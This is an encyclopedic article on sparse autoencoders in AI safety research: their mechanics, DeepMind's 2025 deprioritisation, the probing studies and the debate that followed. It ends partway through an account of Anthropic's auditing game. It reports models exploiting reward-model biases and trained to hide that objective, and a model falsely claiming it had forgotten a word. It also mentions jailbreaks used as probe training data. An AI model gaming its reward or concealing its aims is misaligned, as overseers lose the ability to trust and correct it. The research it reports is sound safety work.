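# Sparse autoencoders in AI safety research since the 2025 reassessment

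## What sparse autoencoders do, and what safety researchers hoped for by the end of 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one into parts that people can try to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, took up SAEs for language models in earnest in 2023, and by 2024 a good part of the field's effort went into them. Much of the appeal was safety. The text that a language model produces may not reflect the computation behind it, so reading the computation directly might expose deception or hidden aims that ordinary testing misses. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results with SAEs and gave fundamental research on them lower priority. It became common to say that safety researchers had cooled on the method, but whether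 they had depends largely on what they had wanted from it.

### Activations and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one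 layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Interpreting a language model by checking what activates each neuron mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

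The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper starts from the idea that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. Early evidence for this came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A model can store features along those too, though this causes some interference between them.

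Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works, a case that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates with colours. The three feature directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction, with any negative result set to zero (a function called ReLU), gives an estimate of that feature's strength. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first and second features are present together, both at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together.

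Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones at angles other than 90 degrees. Real language models seem to have plenty of sparse features to store. Elhage and colleagues note that these models know about people who are only slightly famous, including several of the paper's authors, and that such people are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. They said it was very unclear how far the rest of the toy results carry over to full-sized models.

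If the superposition hypothesis is correct, researchers need to find and study directions in a model's activation space rather than individual neurons. Mathematicians already called this type of problem dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is an approximate method for it that takes relatively little compute.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each of a large number of units, called latents:

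fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second, the decoder, has one direction dᵢ for each latent, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There are usually many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

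The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as L1, which is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by a weight, λ. Fixing the length of the directions stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Training uses no labels. Researchers hope that the directions that allow a sparse reconstruction are also the ones the model uses for concepts. Papers in the field often use "feature" for both the latent and the concept it supposedly stands for, although the latent may not match that concept.

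A small example shows what the penalty does. Take the activation (3, 4) and a dictionary with three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two latents can rebuild it, at strengths 3 and 4:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

So can one latent, at strength 5:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, and any blend of the two has a penalty in between, so training favours the single latent.

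However, the L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of its latents. If λ is 1 and the third latent has strength *s*, the loss is (5 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 4.5. The SAE then rebuilds (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). This systematic error is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it significantly harmed their own SAEs.

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions and gets 3, 4 and 5. If all three values went through to the decoder, the sum would be (6, 8), twice the right answer, so the first two must be set to zero. An L1-trained SAE has to learn encoder weights and negative biases that do this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the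 others to zero. With k = 1, only the 5 remains, and the reconstruction is exact. The loss no longer needs a sparsity penalty, so TopK also avoids shrinkage.

TopK uses exactly *k* latents for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average. BatchTopK, which appeared in July 2024, does that by selecting the largest values across a whole batch. With 1,000 tokens and *k* = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest values, regardless of which tokens they belong to. JumpReLU instead sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so in the earlier example a threshold of 4.5 would leave only the 5. The threshold has no usable gradient, so training has to approximate one.

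None of these rules removes a problem in the worked example. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", and the model handles them as two separate concepts. If red triangles are common in the data, the SAE may well learn a "red triangle" latent anyway, because it can then rebuild the activation with one active latent instead of two. Sparsity is a proxy for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token, which could rebuild every activation perfectly without revealing anything.

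### Naming latents and testing the names

Training an SAE produces a very long list of numbered, unlabeled directions. To interpret a latent, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages that activate it most. For latent 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, nearly all of these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also activates on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

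With millions of latents, nobody can do this by hand, so researchers give the passages to a language model and ask it for a description, a method called automatic interpretation. To check a description, they can ask a model to predict from it where the latent will fire in new text, or to grade how well it matches the text where the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of a few latents on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. It proved much harder to measure whether a latent fires every time its concept comes up.

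Descriptions also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "fires on the word stop" still scored highly. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called automatic interpretation useful but warned of systematic biases. The logit lens, another source of labels, does not use input texts. It multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens, which shows the words the latent makes more likely.

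These methods yield a guess about what a latent represents, which researchers test by intervening. In steering, they add or subtract the latent's direction while the model runs, or hold the latent at a chosen strength. With the bridge latent held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in code. Raising it made the model print an error message for code that had no bug, and pushing it far below zero made the model give the output that buggy code would have produced without its bug. These strengths are well outside the normal range, so the results are better evidence of the effects a direction can have than of its effects in ordinary use.

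Ablation, which sets a latent to zero to see what changes, stays closer to ordinary conditions. Templeton and colleagues tried it on the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, which the model completes with "sad". The two latents whose removal most weakened "sad" relative to "happy" stood for a wish to be alone and for sadness. Picking the most active latents was less informative, since it turned up one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

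The main alternative to SAEs is the linear probe, a much older and simpler method. A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. To detect toxicity, for instance, researchers record the activations on toxic and non-toxic texts, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · x + b* is positive when the activations *x* come from toxic texts and negative otherwise. Researchers have to think of each concept in advance and collect examples of it. An SAE requires neither step, but takes far more compute to train. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods by building probe directions from the same few examples that had led them to their SAE latents. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. The comparison covered only a few cases with very little data, and they left open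 whether the SAE's advantage would matter in practice.

### From one layer to GPT-4

In October 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. That model was far smaller than commercial ones, and people doubted whether the method would work on larger models.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed the doubts in May 2024. Its SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and read the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token. The team found latents for famous people and countries, and also for flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. For 82% of the latents sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.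 Randomly chosen latents also scored as clearly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. The paper was cautious about the alarming latents, since a latent for lying shows that a model represents lies but does not show that it tells them.

OpenAI then published a paper in June 2024 by Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their main engineering advance was to reduce the number of dead latents, which stop firing during training. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's.

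In its April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In July the team introduced its JumpReLU SAEs and gave outsiders early access to a set for Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. That set became the public suite Gemma Scope, which let academics and hobbyists study SAEs without paying to train them. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists dozens of posts from 2024. Researchers were also developing more variants, including transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer, and crosscoders, which cover several layers or two models with one dictionary. The term "sparse dictionary" covers the whole family.

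### Two different hopes

Chris Olah of Anthropic said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the field's impact on safety increasingly seemed to him to depend on the question of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-authored, explains why. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would *never* deliberately deceive or manipulate. Testing can't provide that confidence, because there are always inputs nobody has tried. A complete list of the model's features might, since it would allow claims about "all" or "none" of them. It would also help with dangers nobody had thought to look for.

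Researchers call this idea enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues had in mind claims such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of features that compute something together). They rejected the naive version, which is to check that the list contains no deception feature, because any model that understands the world will represent deception somehow. Even the subtler claims require the list to be complete and its entries accurate, since a single missing feature could be the one that matters.

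The other, much more modest hope was that an SAE might reveal things about a model that researchers would not have thought to look for, which they could then check by other means. For example, when Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it replied that it had. Just before that reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they raised the latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. The team said they might not have predicted this latent in advance, which they would have needed to do to train a linear probe for it.

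For this second use, a dictionary may still be worth training even if half its latents are junk, as long as the other half suggest good experiments. But it has to be more useful than easier ways of getting ideas, such as reading a model's outputs or asking the model questions. The same papers expressed both hopes, and a result that rules out the first can leave the second largely unaffected.

### Known defects

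By the end of 2024 there was already a strong case against the hope that SAEs would give a complete list of a model's features, and much of it came from the groups that had built the largest SAEs.

**Missing features.** Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own latent. The chance was even when the concept's share of the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require something like a billion live latents. The team suspected that Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. Other latents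 can sometimes represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, though someone searching the list of latents for New York City would not find it.

**Reconstruction error.** Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions. The model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which uses the damage from setting the activations to zero as its baseline. That measure makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee also published evidence that SAE errors are "pathological", in his word, rather than random noise.

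**Splitting and absorption.** The smallest Anthropic SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each narrower than the original. This feature splitting suggests that there may be no single correct list of features to find. Absorption, named in the September 2024 paper *A is for Absorption*, is a worse problem. Suppose one latent stands for "word beginning with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can activate fewer latents by folding the S information into the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive on that word. The passages that activate the general latent most strongly still look right, but the latent misses some S words that nobody would guess. This makes it harder to compile a complete list of features or to use a single latent as an alarm.

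**Dependence on training data.** An SAE learns from the text its makers run through the model. Templeton and colleagues used text that resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and included no conversations in the format that users see. They were encouraged that their latents carried over to images, which are very different from that text. But a November 2024 post in the *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index concluded that SAEs depend heavily on their dataset. Its test case was the direction in a model's activations that governs refusals. Models learn refusal mostly from chat-style training, as they do many of the other behaviours that safety researchers would most like to inspect.

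## February and March 2025: the probing results and Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise

By early 2025 researchers could measure how well an SAE rebuilt activations and how readable its latents were. They couldn't tell from these measures whether the latents matched the concepts a model actually uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. Two projects therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, probing, and compared them with a simpler tool, an ordinary linear probe on the activations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan are authors on both.

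### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The team ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activation for the last token of each text. They then used a probe to predict the answer from that activation.

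To build an SAE probe, they passed the activations through a Gemma Scope SAE and kept the *k* latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents alone, with *k* set to 16 or 128. The SAE loses some information, so they expected these probes to do slightly worse when clean data was plentiful. But a classifier that can only use a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to latch onto accidents in its training data, and they hoped this would pay off when the data was poor. They tried four kinds of difficulty:

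- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- class imbalance, with "yes" examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- distribution shift, with test texts unlike the training texts (for example, translated into another language, or about cartoon characters instead of historical figures)

They used five baselines, all on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored every method by its AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

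With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on held-out validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in test score measures how much SAEs would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data.

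SAE probes did not improve test scores on average. With plentiful data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. When data was scarce or imbalanced, it picked SAE probes more often, on as many as 40 datasets, but the average score did not improve at any setting. Validation data is unreliable for choosing a probe when its labels are wrong or the test texts are different, so for label noise and distribution shift the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage under noise and often did worse under shift. The team also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

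The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail under distribution shift. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. It was less active on the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and it did not fire on the French at all. This latent was much closer to detecting a string of English words than a concept, unlike Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, which had recognised the bridge in Japanese and Russian.

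The team also checked whether the SAE probes relied on latents that only happened to match the training labels. On three tasks, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the question, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight latents. These gains were small compared with the AUC the probes had lost under shift, so most of that loss came from the latents themselves.

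### Results that looked good at first

People can look up what an SAE probe's latents respond to, an advantage that AUC does not capture. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that fired mostly on full stops could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often ended with a space. A probe trained on this dataset would partly learn to detect punctuation, and it would fail on new text without this quirk.

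Kantamneni and colleagues first thought that only SAEs could reveal this kind of flaw. Nanda then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of unrelated text to see what activated it most. Across 2.8 million tokens, punctuation again activated it most.

The team found a similar result with CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label really were ungrammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label on 25% of them. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. However, when the team tested only on sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression, which had been trained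 on those labels. This is one of the few results in the paper where an SAE keeps its lead over the baseline.

The third case was an earlier result from Anthropic. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about biological weapons. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of its value on the last token. The ordinary probes did the same with each number in the raw activations, but this was a weak baseline because a single one of those numbers rarely means anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes access to the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which they beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then built a better baseline that learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. The dot product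 of each token's activation with *q* determines the token's weight, the dot product with *v* gives its score, and the output is the weighted sum of the scores. Against this baseline, the share fell to 8.7%.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, said they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but the advantage kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. They still thought the best case for SAEs was finding flaws in data. SAEs had made these flaws much easier to find, partly because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of the latents. They also suspected that their logistic regression method would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal in a dataset.

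### DeepMind's test: harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which reported an experiment on a single task directly relevant to safety. They wanted a probe that could tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful, and that would keep working on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already enable something that was previously impossible.

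The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Four went into the training data, including a role-play prompt and an apparently meaningless string found by an optimisation algorithm. A jailbroken request still counted as harmful even if the model complied. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a harmful text.

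The prompts for the out-of-distribution test came from other sources, including a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The test also used two jailbreaks absent from training and new harmless wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

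A dense linear probe, which uses the whole activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The team was surprised that such a simple method did so well, and suggested that linear probes could already monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour while using little compute.

Probes on a single SAE latent were much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training data. Probes on about five or more latents closed most of the gap. With around 20 latents, they fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind but, unlike the dense probe, got distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the SAE probes would hold up better than the dense probe on those prompts.

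One possible reason for the SAEs' poor results was their training data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and the team recommends fine-tuning because it is easier. The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

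Part of the remaining gap came from reconstruction error. A dense probe trained on activations rebuilt by the original SAEs scored 0.0018 lower on in-distribution test data than one trained on the real activations, and 0.048 lower out of distribution. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the out-of-distribution drop was 0.039. The SAEs had lost some information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

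The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the dataset. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe was therefore trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They thought that with more time they might have found the problems by other means, such as the method Kantamneni and colleagues used. Because such flaws are in the data rather than the model, an SAE for a small model can also help to check data meant for a larger one.

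It is hard to tell from this experiment what is wrong with SAEs, and Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE has learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which a better SAE could fix. The dictionary may also contain latents for misleading patterns as well as for the real signal, with nothing to steer a probe towards the real signal. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. In hindsight, they were also much less sure that even the best possible SAE should have beaten a linear probe.

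### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing their research direction. They considered these results together with several other findings.

On unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model), they cite *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons by holding the related latents at fixed values. This worked less well than existing methods. On steering, they cite *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had also found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

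SAEs also had positive results, but the team thought that most of those with a clear baseline came from niche or contrived settings. In one, SAEs beat other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. That concept is unusually crisp and probably easy for an SAE to learn. The team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and generate hypotheses about text datasets. It also counted known defects against SAEs, including latents that fail to fire when they should and feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) had described.

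These findings are less independent than they appear. Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team worked on the unlearning paper, and two of the team's members worked on the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Of the three outside projects that the post relies on most, only *AxBench* had no author from the team. However, the team had built Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to hope that SAEs would do well.

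The team was deprioritising only *fundamental* SAE research, and only "for the moment", which is narrower than the post's title suggests. That kind of research had been one of its two main goals in April 2024. The team planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, and it might return to studying them if it found an especially promising direction or if others made progress on the main defects. It said that it did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. But it did not expect them to be a "game-changer" for interpretability, and it speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It was also sceptical of transcoders and crosscoders, which it thought were unlikely to transform the field soon and plausibly never would. It hoped to explain its thinking in more detail, and did so in December 2025.

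The same post contains an example of the work the team was setting aside. Some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The JumpReLU SAEs described in the previous section penalise the number of latents active on each token. Averaged over a dataset, this is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so it makes no difference whether two latents each fire on 5% of tokens or one fires on 10% and the other never does. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so that the penalty for a latent with frequency *f* takes this form:

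f + f²/f₀

If f₀ is 0.1, two latents that each fire on 5% of tokens have a total penalty of 0.15, while a single latent that fires on 10% has a penalty of 0.2. The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team did not know whether this was an improvement, because the frequent latents might represent something real, or the penalty might just split them into rarer latents that were equally hard to interpret. Nobody had tried the new SAEs on probing or steering. A team member said in the comments that they would probably have checked the idea further if they had been continuing with SAEs.

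Smith and colleagues advised others who wanted to improve SAEs to explain a known defect and show that a change reduces it, rather than pursue better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Their example of such work was the Matryoshka SAE, a variant from late 2024 that seemed to reduce absorption substantially. They also wanted SAEs that need less compute, since a rough tool may be good enough for someone who does not need a complete and correct list of features. The team planned to work on model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning), on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

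### The argument over what the results meant

Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, was puzzled by the decision and said on X that he valued unsupervised methods because they were the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that the original hopes for SAEs had three parts: finding things nobody had thought to look for, representing concepts crisply, and breaking activations down completely. The first still looked promising to him, and the experiments had tested the other two.

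Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He thought the experiments had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. That idea could have been true, and he was glad to learn that it apparently wasn't. But he expected that even an SAE that perfectly broke activations down into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than dense probes.

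A reader of Subhash and Josh's post had made much the same objection. The reader suggested that the model may not represent the answer to a question along any single direction at layer 20, or at any layer, or that the answer may depend on many basic concepts. In either case, an ordinary probe can still do fairly well by adding up many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. The reader also thought it unfair to choose a layer because it suited the baselines and then use it for every task. The person who replied conceded that this could favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. They also accepted that the results matter little to anyone who only wants SAEs for discovery, but argued that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and these are not the ones people need.

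To help settle this, another commenter under the DeepMind post suggested testing whether SAEs also do worse than linear probes at predicting what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. The SAE may have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the version in the benchmark labels. A linear probe trained on those labels will match them better. Worse predictions of the model's behaviour would be more damaging to SAEs than a worse match to the labels, but neither paper had tested this.

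Nanda replied to Marks that the probing work was only one reason he had changed his mind, and that it got more attention than it deserved because it appeared in the same post as the decision. He had also been influenced by the failures on other tasks, the growing list of defects, and the difficulty of finding good uses for SAEs, which he thought should have been easier if they were really a great advance. His team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He thought the size of the gap mattered. He would have been content if SAE probes had been slightly worse than linear ones, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, whether or not the SAEs were at fault.

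This argument is strongest for probes on a single latent. With several latents, the gap was small on familiar prompts and clear only on unfamiliar ones. The dense probe also scored above 0.999, so SAEs had almost no room to do better.

Marks accepted much of Nanda's list and agreed that poor reconstruction and messy latents count against SAEs in particular. But he argued that when a method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, this mostly shows that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers only use it as a classifier and never examine its direction. He gave an example from his own work, the auditing game with a hidden objective that Anthropic published the same month, in which a simple semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. Conmy replied that he had become less optimistic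 about interpretability in general and had moved towards other work, but still thought that SAEs had achieved too little for the effort spent on them.

Marks did think SAEs could be tested fairly on classification, by letting a person read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and others had done this in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession was correlated with gender, and then removed the latents that seemed to be about gender. This requires no examples that separate profession from gender. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small automated version of the same idea when they had o1 discard irrelevant latents, and it helped only modestly. Marks acknowledged that someone had since got good results on the biographies by just deleting gendered words. That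 made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, though he thought the argument for it still held.

Rajamanoharan, a lead author on the DeepMind post, took a position between the two. He compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without predefined labels. Such methods are often good for a first look at unfamiliar data, but they tend to leave things out and draw boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a specific hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably test it better. SAEs could therefore still help generate hypotheses, but he did not know whether they did this better than methods that need fewer resources, including ones that use only a model's outputs. He largely agreed with Marks about what strong baselines imply, but thought that methods that are good enough today may not remain so.

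Marks agreed with most of this. He said it had made him notice that he had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's workings, while many other people, perhaps most, had seen them as a step towards enumerative safety. Enumerative safety is the hope for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's features. He granted that those people probably had to change their minds a good deal. Nanda had conceded that the choice of tasks could have been much better. He asked for suggestions and said he was especially keen on tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of Marks's auditing game.

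They still disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks had the impression that Nanda and Rajamanoharan saw nearly all of its value in discovering unexpected problems, whereas he put that share at only about 35%. He thought most of the rest lay in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it could be very hard to distinguish, by examples alone, a model that tells people what it believes to be true from one that tells them what it expects them to believe. A commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, since a team prepared to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

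## March 2025: Anthropic's auditing game with a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published by Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams on 13 March 2025, describes the auditing game that had caught Nanda's interest. Investigators received a model with something wrong with it and had to work out what. This use of SAEs was very different from the probing studies because the investigators did not know which concept to look for.

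In an auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a model, and blue teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the red team knows the flaw, it can check the blue teams' answers, which nobody can do for a model whose flaws are unknown.

### A model that exploits its grader

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to judge answers as people do, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Its answers will still look good wherever the reward model is right, so ordinary testing may not reveal the problem.

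Anthropic's researchers wanted a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, so they invented 52 such biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for dishes such as omelettes. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents that presented the 52 biases as facts about reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers.

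The researchers kept the other five biases for a test. The biases have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so a model that had merely picked up 47 habits should not show the other five. The trained model did exploit these biases, which it had never practised. However, the documents had described those five too and might have taught them directly, so the researchers also tested the model on new biases introduced only at test time. They concluded that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, which they called RM-sycophancy.

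At first the model readily admitted its objective when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained it never to admit the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### The blind game

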